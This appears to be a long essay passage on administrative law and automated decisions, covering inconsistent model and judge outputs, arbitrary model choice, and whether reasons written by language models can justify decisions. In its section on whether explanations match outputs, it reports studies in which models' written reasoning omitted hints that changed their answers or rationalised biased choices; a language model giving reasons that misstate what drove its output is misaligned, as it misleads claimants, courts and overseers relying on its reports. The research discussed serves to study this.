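These are old models, and the researchers chose difficult questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current system would give inconsistent answers on a routine claim. Of the 24 questions on which all three main models were inconsistent, two concerned social security. A smaller check is more useful here. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question on different runs, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to each argument.

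This is a range of defensible answers, or close to one. Judges had disagreed about every one of these cases, and the expert found nothing wrong with the reasoning on either side. A court applying reasonableness review might well uphold both answers. Yet a rounding difference in a data centre may have determined which one the model gave, and having several defensible outcomes does not entitle a decision-maker to pick one by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody case by tossing a coin. Either result may have been defensible, but the Virginia Supreme Court still removed him from the bench permanently.

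Other inconsistencies are plain mistakes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen-3.5-9B, a small language model, answered questions about 30 items in a set of contracts. The researchers set up the request in four ways and repeated each version three times. Repeating a request unchanged produced the same answer. Moving from one version to the next changed 6, 24 and 21 of 90 paired answers, and accuracy ranged from 67% to 83%. The answer never changed for 20 of the 30 items, but four of those 20 answers were wrong.

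A public body that tested such a system by running every file twice would conclude that it was perfectly consistent. The questions here also had known correct answers, so when a changed request turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer was an error rather than a second reasonable reading of the contract.

### Variation among people

Human decision-makers also vary, sometimes widely. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan American data project TRAC, compares immigration judges over the six years to August 2025. In the San Francisco court, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York, the highest rate was 92.4% and the lowest was 2.6%. If the two San Francisco judges had decided the same 100 cases at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 92.

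The judges did not hear the same applicants. The agency that runs the courts says it assigns cases at random within each court. If it does, TRAC argues, judges who decide enough cases should get a similar mix of strong and weak ones. TRAC cautions in *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) that a judge's rate also reflects the types of case on the docket, how many applicants are in detention and current immigration policy. Policy seems to have a large effect. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. In June 2026, judges across the country refused 94.1% of applications. With a refusal rate that high, few judges can still be granting close to 97%, so the six-year figures overstate how much judges differ now.

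*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines about 22,000 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release someone on a personal bond or require cash bail. The same magistrate reached similar results in similar cases 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, a rate the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

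"Similar" here means similar in the court's data, which left out some relevant facts. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for cases that none of the best simple models could explain and read a sample of 100. Every one had an explanation. Some involved mistakes on the form, and in others the magistrate knew about charges in another county. In one pair of family assaults that looked alike in the data, the magistrate released only one of the men because his attack was much less violent. Some apparent inconsistency therefore comes from magistrates considering relevant facts that the data omit.

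It is hard to believe that asylum law allowed both answers in 92 of every 100 San Francisco cases. If the gap is as large as it looks, much of it must consist of wrongful grants or wrongful refusals. A court reviewing one refusal does not normally see how another judge would have decided the same case, so reasonableness review lets some of these errors through without anyone having decided to tolerate them. A public body might argue that courts that accept this much variation between people should also accept a smaller amount between models. The existing system's failure to catch these errors may be a good reason to replace inconsistent officials with a consistent model, but it does not make the model's errors defensible.

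### Whether an arbitrary choice of model makes the outcome arbitrary

Suppose that 78 models pass every test a prison service has set, and that 39 of them would classify a certain prisoner as high-risk. The service installs one of those 39 because the software happened to produce it first. The choice of model determined his classification, but nothing in the service's criteria favoured that model, so the criteria don't explain why he was classified as high-risk rather than low-risk. On this argument, the classification is arbitrary even if a careful official could have reached it.

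The argument assumes that the choice of model affects the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had generally not tested this. An official who reads the file herself may reach the same decision whichever model's score she sees. But if she must adopt the output, as Australian assessors must with home-care funding, a model that gives a different output changes the claimant's result.

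The service could add a tie-breaker, but that may not narrow the choice to one model. Marx and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data by favouring models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and others. They found 102 models within one percentage point of the best on that measure too.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that an arbitrary decision, taken by itself, wrongs anyone. Creel is a philosopher and Hellman a law professor, and their main examples are hiring and lending. A rejected job applicant who calls a decision arbitrary might mean that it was unpredictable, that no rule governed it, or that it was unreasonable. They think the first complaint depends on something else, such as a promise to use certain criteria. The second rarely fits an algorithm, which follows rules and gives the same result for the same input. (The experiments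 with repeated legal questions have since shown that language models can be an exception.)

They interpret the third complaint as saying that the employer's software is bad at finding the workers the employer wants. That is bad for the employer, but an employer owes applicants no duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. If the software excluded an applicant because of her race, that would wrong her, and the wrong would be discrimination.

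Creel and Hellman worry about one system excluding the same person everywhere. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are the best qualified. Two equally accurate models each find nine of the ten, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. If only one employer uses the model that misses Juan, he can apply elsewhere. He may never get an interview if every employer uses it, or uses models fitted to the same data that make the same mistake. A more accurate system can also exclude someone everywhere, but an arbitrary exclusion on that scale has no justification. Creel and Hellman propose keeping several good models and picking one at random for each decision, so that Juan and Alice each miss some opportunities but not all of them.

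The first part of this reply gives a public body little support. Creel and Hellman limit it to fields in which no specific criteria guide the decision, and they make an exception for criminal justice, where the interests at stake create a duty of accuracy. Home care resembles criminal justice in this respect. The employer is free to choose badly at its own expense, but the public body must weigh the factors specified in the statute, and the claimant can insist that it does so.

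Their worry about exclusion, however, applies especially to public bodies. Juan can try other employers, but there may be only one body that can award a claimant home care. When officials decided, a fresh assessment might bring her a different official with a different view of the falls, but she can't get that second opinion from a single fixed model.

Picking a model at random for each claimant would end that uniformity, but it would also make the public body's decisions uncomfortably like Judge Shull's. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. In their test, this policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with an average of 43.0% for the single models they started from. It also missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for the single models. They defend the policy on the principle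 that doubt should favour the person who faces punishment, and they acknowledge the harm to public safety. Unlike the accident of which model came first, that principle gives the prisoner a reason for his score. It is harder to apply to welfare. The equivalent for home care would be to award the most hours that any good model recommends, but if the budget is fixed, other claimants would get fewer hours.

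### The home-care claimant and three models

Suppose the public body in the home-care case, where anything from 20 to 30 hours is defensible, fits three models to its past awards. On average, each comes within two hours of what officials decided. For the claimant who fell twice last winter, they give 22, 27 and 8 hours. The 8 is indefensible, even though the model that produced it is as accurate on average as the other two.

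If all three models had given 8, their agreement would not make the figure defensible. They share training data, and if officials seldom recorded falls in the old files, all three may fail to account for a risk that the statute requires the body to consider.

Past awards can be some evidence of what is defensible. If experienced officials gave people in her position anything from 20 to 30 hours, that suggests reasonable people differ about such cases, although, given the asylum and bail figures, some of those awards may have been mistakes. A court could learn this from the awards without knowing how many models someone had fitted to them.

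Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on what the law requires the body to decide. If a payment goes to everyone over 70, each claimant's case has only one lawful answer, even if models disagree. If the body must decide how much a daughter's evening visits should count, several answers are defensible, even if it has only ever built one model. The premise then holds for both the 22 hours and the 27, but the claimant can still ask why she got 22. She could dispute an official's explanation that he had relied more heavily on the daughter's visits, but she would have nothing to dispute if the body could say only that it had installed the first model instead of the second.

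## Whether reasons written by a system can justify its decision

The argument for deference also assumes that a court can tell whether an outcome is defensible. Judges usually decide this by reading the reasons given with the decision. But the page of reasons the language model wrote for its 27 hours may have had no effect on the number, and legal scholars disagree about whether this matters.

### What reasons are for

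Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, take two purposes of giving reasons from an English judgment, *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (2000). Reasons tell the losing side why it lost, and having to write them "concentrates the mind", which makes the result more likely to rest on the evidence. The Supreme Court of Canada similarly said in *Vavilov* that officials who draft reasons examine their own thinking more carefully. *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov*, a commentary, describes the Court's approach as a trade in which public bodies justify their decisions and courts respect them in return.

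Written reasons give a court both an argument that the outcome is justified and a report of how the deciding body reached it. A judge can check the argument without knowing who wrote it, but the report can be false even if the argument is good. When an official writes honestly about her own decision, the argument and the report are the same, so courts have seldom had to say which they rely on. They have come closest to doing so in cases about reasons given late.

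### Reasons composed after the decision

The leading American case is *SEC v Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, because it thought that earlier court rulings on the duties of managers forbade the purchases. The Supreme Court held that the rulings did not forbid them. In court, the Commission also defended its order by citing its own experience of reorganisations. That might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court sent the case back. The Commission then reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

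So the same outcome failed with one set of reasons and passed with another. The rule was more than a formality, even though the Commission reached the same result both times. Congress had given the choice to the Commission, and the Commission's lawyers could not make it in court. The Commission might also have decided differently once it saw that its original reason was bad.

English courts are a little more flexible. In *Ermakov* (1995), a London council refused to house a man and gave its reason in a letter. When he challenged the refusal, an official swore that the real reason was different. The Court of Appeal said a public body may clarify its reasons in court, and in exceptional cases correct or add to them, but may not replace them. In *Nash* (2001), the High Court added that judges should consider whether there is a real risk that someone wrote the later reasons to support a decision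 already made.

Reasons given at the time of a decision may also not be the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the US Commerce Secretary had added a citizenship question to the census, explaining that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support asking the question, but sent the decision back because the record showed that the Secretary had wanted the question long before the Department of Justice requested it, and that his staff had looked for a department to make the request. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications".

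A public body could avoid the problem in *Ermakov* by having a language model write the reasons before the decision goes out. But if a learned model has already set the number of hours, a letter the language model then writes to defend that number is no more a record of how the body decided than the Commission's courtroom argument was. A language model that writes its reasons first and the number last is harder to classify, because the reasons might have shaped the number.

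### Diab's argument

The fullest case for accepting such reasons comes from the Canadian law professor Robert Diab. Earlier scholars had assumed that an AI system could not meet the *Vavilov* standard because its workings were opaque and it could give no reasons. Diab (2025), in *Vavilov and Generative AI*, replies that language models now do give reasons. His argument has three premises:

1. *Vavilov* tests whether the stated reasons are cogent, and does not test how someone or something produced them.
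2. A language model that has the parties' submissions and the relevant law can write cogent reasons.
3. Those reasons must meet the standard that courts apply to reasons written by people, and no higher one.

Therefore a decision made by a language model can be reasonable.

Diab thinks that *Vavilov* leaves open the possibility that reasons written by a system can justify its decision, though many such decisions could still fail review. In *Vavilov at 5*, the preface to the journal issue containing his article, Daly, Kennedy and Mancini summarise his answer as "yes", with caveats.

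Statements by Canadian judges support the first premise. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a visa applicant complained that the government had used software called Chinook to process his file. The Federal Court replied that its task was to determine, from the record and the decision, whether the decision was reasonable. In a passage quoted in Torkin Manes' *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, the judge says that the answer determines the case whether or not anyone used artificial intelligence. The applicants in *Mehrara* (2024) tried to show that an officer who used Chinook could not have read their evidence in the time available. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the court considered their estimate untested and continued to presume that the officer had considered everything. But both courts accepted that an officer had made the decision,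 so neither had to address decisions made by software.

In *Cojocaru* (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not by itself invalidate a judgment. This supports Diab's argument, because it means that a judge need not have written the reasons himself. But the Court added that the judgment would fail if a reasonable person would conclude from the copying that the judge had not put his mind to the issues, so the origin of the text still mattered as evidence of whether he had.

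Diab supports the second premise with recent experiments in which language models, given the submissions and the law, produced persuasive and legally grounded reasons. Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases in the US Supreme Court, ran a test of this kind in 2024, giving Claude 3 Opus the briefs from 37 cases that the Court had decided that term and asking it to decide them. It reached the Court's result in 27, and he often found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's in the other ten. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) are unconvinced by such experiments and argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, partly because the results are brittle and partly because a persuasive opinion is not evidence of a sound method.

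Their criticism does not refute the second premise, which requires only that some opinions be cogent. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and it would be odd to claim now that none can write a page of reasons that a court would accept from an official. But Unikowsky's test does not show how well a model would do without good briefs. The briefs he used already contained the best arguments for both sides, written by some of the best lawyers in the country, while a home-care claimant may have sent in only a form and a doctor's note.

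The argument depends most on its first premise, which is also the least secure. Under *Vavilov*, judges must start with the reasons in order to understand "the reasoning process followed by the decision maker". On the natural reading of those words, the reasons have to report how the body decided as well as defend the result. Diab could answer that courts have only ever had access to that process through the text, and have managed without more direct access.

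### The objection that the basis stays hidden

Diab rejects the view that, because an AI decision's true basis is a technical process nobody can read, the decision remains unreasonable however good its reasons are. Law360's *Duty to give AI reasons* takes a position close to that view, arguing that a decision's legitimacy depends on the reasoning behind it and that many AI tools are opaque both to the officials who use them and to the people affected.

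Sarid and Ben-Zvi explain what the claimant loses by distinguishing three kinds of answer to the question "why?". A normative reason is a fact that supports an action. A motivating reason is something the person believed supported the action and acted on. A causal explanation describes what produced the action, such as the activity of certain neurons. In their example, someone who cannot digest lactose turns down a cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk, so she has a motivating reason but no normative one. They argue that administrative law is mostly concerned with motivating reasons, as the census case shows. The Court there asked for the Secretary's own reason for the citizenship question, not whether a good reason existed.

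An official who acts on a prediction that nobody can explain cannot give a reason about the case itself. She can offer only second-order reasons, meaning reasons for trusting the system, such as its test results. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare her to an administrator who denies a claim for benefits, declines to say why, and instead describes how she was appointed and how careful she is to avoid bias. That description may be true and reassuring, but it fails to treat the claimant as someone capable of understanding why the state denied the claim.

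They consider this a drawback, but accept that accurate and cheap predictions may be worth it. They also worry about many small drawbacks adding up. The sociologist Max Weber used "disenchantment" for the modern conviction that we could find out how anything works if we wanted to. If officials relied on opaque predictions for bail, benefits and visas, people would lose that conviction about their own government, even if every prediction were sound.

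Sarid and Ben-Zvi were writing about systems that return only a prediction. A language model seems to supply the missing reasons, because it gives the claimant a page that she can read and dispute. But if the page misdescribes how the decision was reached, she may be worse off than with no reasons at all. She could spend her whole challenge proving that her daughter visits less often than stated, when the visits had no effect on the number.

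A recent American ruling suggests one way around the objection. Officials at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, asked ChatGPT whether particular grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and used its answers to justify terminating them. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled on the matter on 7 May 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* quotes the court as treating the classifications as the government's own, because the officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the rationales. But the claim was constitutional, and the court was deciding who was responsible for the classifications. A body can be held responsible for a text it adopts even if the text does not describe the actual reasons for the decision.

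### Whether explanations match what drove the output

How serious the objection is depends partly on how often explanations of a system's output describe what produced it. Researchers have studied this for two kinds of explanation.

The first kind comes from attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Suppose a home-care model adds 10 hours if a person has fallen twice or cannot wash without help, and the claimant meets both conditions. One method removes one fact at a time. Without the falls, she would still get the 10 hours because she cannot wash without help, and if she could wash, she would still get them because of the falls. This method therefore gives each fact a contribution of zero. Another method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, adds the facts one by one in every possible order and averages each fact's contribution. Whichever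 fact comes first adds 10 hours and the second adds nothing, so each gets a contribution of 5. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so a letter that gave the claimant only one would mislead her.

Methods for explaining a model's output often conflict in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six popular attribution methods on several datasets, including the COMPAS data on reoffending. The methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most, and sometimes about whether a fact had raised or lowered the score. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements in their own work, and most had no principled way to resolve them. A public body faced with conflicting explanations could choose the method whose explanation looked most lawful.

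The second kind of explanation is a language model's own written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this reasoning includes what influenced the model's answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a judge should not treat length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

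A benefit claim file contains plenty of things that could act as unintended hints, such as an assessor's remark that the family seems demanding. An older experiment is closer to what would worry a discrimination lawyer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two early language models short scenes in which either of two people, of different races for example, might have done something wrong. Each scene contained a little evidence against both people, and the researchers then swapped that evidence between them. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer, but sometimes a model blamed the same person both times and based its explanation on whatever evidence now pointed to that person, so each explanation looked fair when read alone.

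Other measurements are more favourable to the models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used no hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models answered yes both times, or no both times, and changed the facts or the criterion in their reasoning to fit. The revised paper found such pairs in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The low rate shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely contradicts itself on questions of this type. Its written reasoning may still be incomplete, since the same model usually did not mention hints.

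In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found a likely explanation for some of the difference. It repeated the test with clues that took several steps to work out, and the models then nearly always wrote the steps down. A model seems to reveal the steps it needs to write down to reach an answer. A legal puzzle with several conditions may require such steps. Choosing a number between 20 and 30 probably doesn't, since a model could pick 27, or favour lower awards in certain postcodes, without writing out any reasoning.

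The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and the results vary so much between models and tasks that no single rate would help a judge. The results do establish that a system's reasoning can be cogent even when a hidden influence is present, and that a reader who has only the text cannot detect that influence.

### Whether officials' reasons are any better

Defenders of automation reply that people are opaque as well. An official's decision comes from processes in her brain that she cannot observe, and the reasons in her letter may be a rationalisation. If courts accept such reasons from people, then under the third premise of Diab's argument they should also accept them from a language model.

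Sarid and Ben-Zvi think that this confuses causal explanations with motivating reasons. Courts want to know what an official thought supported her decision, not what her neurons were doing, and people can generally report such reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that officials sometimes lie or misjudge their own motives, but regard these as errors in particular cases, which other people can recognise because they think in much the same way as the officials.

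Psychologists have found that people can easily be led to give false explanations of their own choices. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed the swap, they explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been their reasons for choosing the other one.

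A quick judgment about a face differs greatly from a written decision on a file. An official who has to draft her reasons before she decides may notice that they do not support the outcome she expected. Judges report this experience, and the court in *Flannery* presumably had it in mind. A language model that writes its reasons before it answers may get some of the same benefit, but one that writes reasons to fit a score it has been given cannot. The timing of the reasons therefore seems a better ground for distrust than the fact that a machine wrote them.

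An American court can look behind the official record if there is a strong showing that officials acted in bad faith, as in the census case. Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out that this test cannot apply to an algorithm, which never shows bad faith. However, an expert can give a language model the same file a hundred times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official who remembers the first version. A court could therefore in principle learn more about the model than about the official, but courts have no routine procedure for this yet, and the claimant would usually have to pay for the expert.

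### Pasquale's case for human reasoners

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), the law professor Frank Pasquale argues that in many cases the law should require a person to work out the reasons in response to the claimant's arguments, even if automated systems could explain their decisions better. He makes exceptions for simple, low-stakes matters, such as red-light camera tickets and online fishing licences, provided that people can appeal to a human being.

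One example is Nevada's plan to use a Google system for unemployment benefit appeals. The system reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and drafts a ruling, which a human referee either signs or revises. The state expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. Experts quoted in the press warned that a court could not then replace the referee's findings of fact with its own. If a referee carelessly signed a mistaken draft, the court would therefore defer to it as if she had weighed the evidence herself.

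Pasquale rejects the comparison of the system to a law clerk who drafts for a judge, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while the model predicts the next word. This argument is about what the model is, and it does little to weaken Diab's position, since a judge can test the logic of a draft without deciding whether its author understood it.

His legal argument is stronger. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a bridge that threatened a site sacred to Aboriginal women, a statute required the minister to consider the representations people had sent him, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had not considered them, because he had to know what they said and form his own view of their worth. In *Carrascalao* (2017), another Australian minister had cancelled two men's visas on more than 700 pages of material. The court found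 that he had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases, too little time to have considered their merits. By that measure, a referee who clears a contested appeal in five minutes would need to explain how they had considered its merits.

These rulings depended on statutes that gave a duty to a particular minister, and a legislature could write a different statute. Pasquale also accepts that courts will struggle to prove that an official did not think, and the applicants in *Mehrara* failed with an argument about time similar to one that succeeded in *Carrascalao*. Some Canadian bodies have nonetheless agreed with Pasquale. Slaw's *Could Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Writing Improve Access to Justice?* reports that the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal bans AI from its decision-writing because it considers adjudication "a human responsibility". Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence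 in reasons for decision*, describes a Quebec ruling that set aside a labour arbitrator's award because he had used AI to help write his reasons.

### Reasons for 27 hours and reasons for 8

Suppose an employee of the home-care body gives a language model the claimant's details and asks for reasons to award 27 hours. She then enters the same details in a new session and asks for reasons to award 8. Both answers are fluent and mention all three considerations in the statute, and a reader who had only the answers would find them equally convincing. In the first, the falls outweigh the daughter's help, while in the second, the daughter provides dependable daily support and the falls were isolated events last winter.

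A judge who has the file can tell the two pages apart. Eight hours a week is a little under 70 minutes a day for someone who cannot wash or dress without help, and the daughter comes most evenings but not in the mornings. On the second page, "most evenings" becomes daily support and the mornings are left out. The 8-hour allocation would therefore fail review, just as it did without reasons. The judge can reach this conclusion without knowing that a machine wrote the page or that the number came before the reasons.

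To that extent Diab is right, and the second premise of the argument for deference can hold for a decision with machine-written reasons. But the judge can rely on those reasons only where she has checked them against the file, and fluent writing makes errors harder to find. The burden of checking falls first on the claimant, who has to show a serious flaw in a text that a system produced in seconds and could replace just as quickly.

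Suppose the employee asks for 21 hours instead of 8. The page for 21 emphasizes the daughter's visits, while the page for 27 emphasizes the falls. Neither distorts the file, and a judge would uphold whichever one accompanied the decision. The two pages resemble the opposite but equally sound answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test. The claimant who gets 21 hours has a page that attributes the difference to her daughter's help and does not mention the actual cause, which was the employee's request.

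The rules in *Chenery* and *Ermakov* were meant for this sort of page, and a court that knew the order of events could treat it as a defence composed after the decision. In the original version of the case, where the model chose 27 itself, nobody knows whether the decision or the reasons came first. The claimant's best hope would be to have the body rerun her file several times without the falls. If the answer stayed at 27, and no other fact in the file had the same effect as the falls, she would have evidence that the body ignored something the statute required it to consider. That is a ground of review in all four countries, even if the reasons are well written.

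## Whether courts should review the outcome or the system

Sometimes a court has no reasons to check against the file. When the learned model in the home-care case gives 22 hours, the public body cannot truthfully say why, because nobody there knows. It can offer only second-order reasons, such as which past awards the developers used and how accurate the model was on test cases. First-order reasons would explain why this claimant got 22 hours and not 28. The argument for deference requires that a court can tell whether an outcome is defensible, and it is disputed whether second-order reasons are enough for that.

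Courts do not always insist on first-order reasons, even from people. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, cites the law professor Adrian Vermeule, who calls it "pathological" to demand such reasons when an agency must decide under deep uncertainty. In *Baltimore Gas*, for example, the American nuclear regulator had to make an assumption about whether stored waste would leak over many years, and nobody could verify any assumption. A home-care claim is rarely uncertain in that way, and an official who had read the file could say why she chose 22.

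### Coglianese and Lehr's case for reviewing the system

Coglianese and Lehr argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that American agencies can lawfully rely on learned models that nobody can fully explain. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders see information the government holds, from "reasoned" transparency, which gives them an explanation of what it did. Learned models mainly threaten reasoned transparency, since publishing the code does not make a complex model understandable.

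They test their argument on decisions that rest entirely on a system's output, including those that an official signs as a formality. The home-care awards would therefore count.

In Coglianese and Lehr's view, a court applying the "arbitrary and capricious" test should ask whether the agency made a clear error of judgment in designing and validating the system. The agency would have to disclose what the model predicts and its objective function, the formula developers use to score the model's performance. That formula can contain policy choices. For example, an agency that awards home-care hours might count an award five hours too low as twice as bad as one five hours too high. The agency would have to justify such choices under its statute, answer serious public objections and show by testing that the system does what it is meant to do. Coglianese and Lehr think it will usually be enough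 to show that the system has a lawful purpose, works correctly and is being used as intended. The agency would not have to explain any particular result in intuitive terms.

They compare this to using a thermometer. An official who penalises a business for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show only that the thermometer is accurate and that someone used it properly. But the law on food storage makes the temperature decisive, and a second thermometer can check the first. Under the home-care statute, the body must weigh three considerations, and the number of hours of care a claimant should receive is not something anyone can measure.

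Coglianese and Lehr's main precedent is *Alaska v Lubchenco* (2011). A federal agency had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered because a statistical model predicted their decline. The agency had run more than 10,000 trials, and independent scientists had reviewed the model. The version the agency considered most realistic gave a 26% chance of extinction within a century. Alaska objected that the agency had not explained why it preferred that version to the other 30 it could have built from the same variables. The court upheld the listing. According to Coglianese and Lehr, it relied on peer review and predictive performance and did not ask why the model performed well.

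*Machine Rulemaking* interprets the same case differently. The whale model had parts that a judge could understand, such as the number of whales that killer whales eat, so she could ask whether each assumption was sensible. With many learned models, nobody can connect the parts to anything in the world. A judge might have to decide whether the developers chose the right mathematical procedure for adjusting the model's numbers, and she is unlikely to decide that well even with experts on both sides.

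For decisions about individuals, Coglianese and Lehr apply due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They would give the claimant the data the body holds about her, the system's error rate on test cases, and proof that the program ran without glitches. She could then show that the body had recorded one fall when there were two, but not that the model had given the falls too little weight, or none.

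### The invented drug-safety and disability-claims rules

*Machine Rulemaking* agrees that an agency can probably pass the legal test with second-order reasons. But it objects that the agency could still be acting irrationally, because a carefully designed model can produce arbitrary outputs. It develops this objection through hypothetical rules.

In one example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that a drug is extremely likely to harm children if it is taken by mouth, has a certain chemical structure and contains certain ingredients. The FDA doesn't know why that combination would be dangerous and cannot confirm the finding in its historical data. But the model has done very well in earlier tests, so the agency requires manufacturers to do extra testing on any drug with all three features.

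In the other, the Social Security Administration (SSA) has a backlog of disability claims. It trains a model on old claims and officials' decisions on them. The model rates how likely each new claim is to succeed, approves those with very high ratings, and moves those with very low ratings to the back of the queue. In tests, it was as accurate as officials on these clear cases.

(A third invented rule causes no difficulty. A financial regulator's model flags companies that make a certain kind of loan, and the regulator confirms the pattern from its own enforcement records. It can then defend its rule without mentioning the model.)

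Both agencies could describe careful work to a court. But Amazon's engineers spent about four years on a model for selecting job applicants, and after a year they found that it was marking down résumés containing the word "women's". Most of the résumés they had trained it on came from men. They corrected the faults they could find, but could not be sure that the model would not discriminate in other ways, and they abandoned it. Coglianese and Lehr could fairly answer that this model would have failed their test, since it did not do what Amazon wanted. Their test is less effective for a model that passes its trials and later goes wrong unnoticed. People would notice a tool that recommended only men, but the FDA might take years to discover that its model was wrong about drugs not yet on sale.

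Suppose that, under the disability rule, the SSA had an experienced official sort the claims instead of a model. No court could be certain that she would never act arbitrarily, yet many American rules give officials this much discretion. *Machine Rulemaking* distinguishes her from the model because she knows she may have to explain herself to a manager or on appeal, and because she understands what disability benefits are for. If she noticed that she was delaying only people called Daniel, she would realise that something had gone wrong, whereas the model would keep delaying them. An official may have prejudices that she does not notice, but a model trained on her decisions may learn those too.

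*Machine Rulemaking* also reports views that fall between these two positions. Katherine Strandburg (2019) accepts that opaque systems are hard to fit into American rules on reason-giving, but suggests that describing a model's components, training data and test results could be enough. She also observes that the law demands reasons from people because they are opaque and prone to error. Cameron Averill (2024) is closer to Coglianese and Lehr and thinks that at least some algorithms should survive review, because the agency can give its reasons for adopting the system as a whole. If the model changes with use, the agency need only explain why it expects no dramatic change. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho (2020) also expect agencies to survive review, but regard this as a defect in the law. They doubt that judicial review will lead to systematic scrutiny, and want a new structure of accountability.

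There is broad agreement that an agency can often satisfy the test as it stands, but disagreement about whether passing it should protect the results. *Machine Rulemaking* looks for protection in continued checks after an agency starts using a model. Individual review is another possibility, since a court can tolerate a general rule that is sometimes wrong if the people it wrongly affects can have their own results examined. A claimant whose disability claim the SSA refuses can ask a federal court whether substantial evidence supports the refusal. But if the model has moved her claim to the back of the queue, she may have no final decision to take to court, even though she is living without the money while she waits.

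### What an average says about one claim

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims, each with one correct answer, and gets 95% of them right. The other 500 people get the wrong decision, but the system's accuracy may still be a good reason to use it. If officials would have been right 92% of the time, they would have made 800 errors, 300 more than the system.

However, officials and the system would not misjudge all the same people. If both would misjudge the same 200 people, the system corrects 600 of the officials' errors but wrongly decides 300 claims that officials would have decided correctly. A court that upheld those 300 decisions because the system is 95% accurate would, in effect, be relying on the results of other people's claims.

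The errors may also fall more heavily on one group. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claimants have a rare condition that the old files hardly mention, and the system gets every one of them wrong. If it makes only 300 errors among the other 9,800, it is about 97% accurate for them and still 95% accurate overall.

A judge would be mistaken to start from the view that any given decision is probably right because the system is 95% accurate, since the cases she sees are not a random sample. If half of the 500 people with wrong answers go to court, along with one in a hundred of the 9,500 with right answers, she will see 250 wrong decisions and 95 right ones, so about 72% of the decisions she reviews will be wrong. The real proportions could be very different, since many people with good claims never sue, and she could not learn them from the system's test results.

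Average accuracy can also hide large errors in awards of hours. A home-care model can come within two hours of officials' awards on average across 1,000 people even if it is 20 hours out for 20 of them, provided that it is within about an hour and a half for the rest. The model that gave the home-care claimant an indefensible 8 hours could have been this accurate on average.

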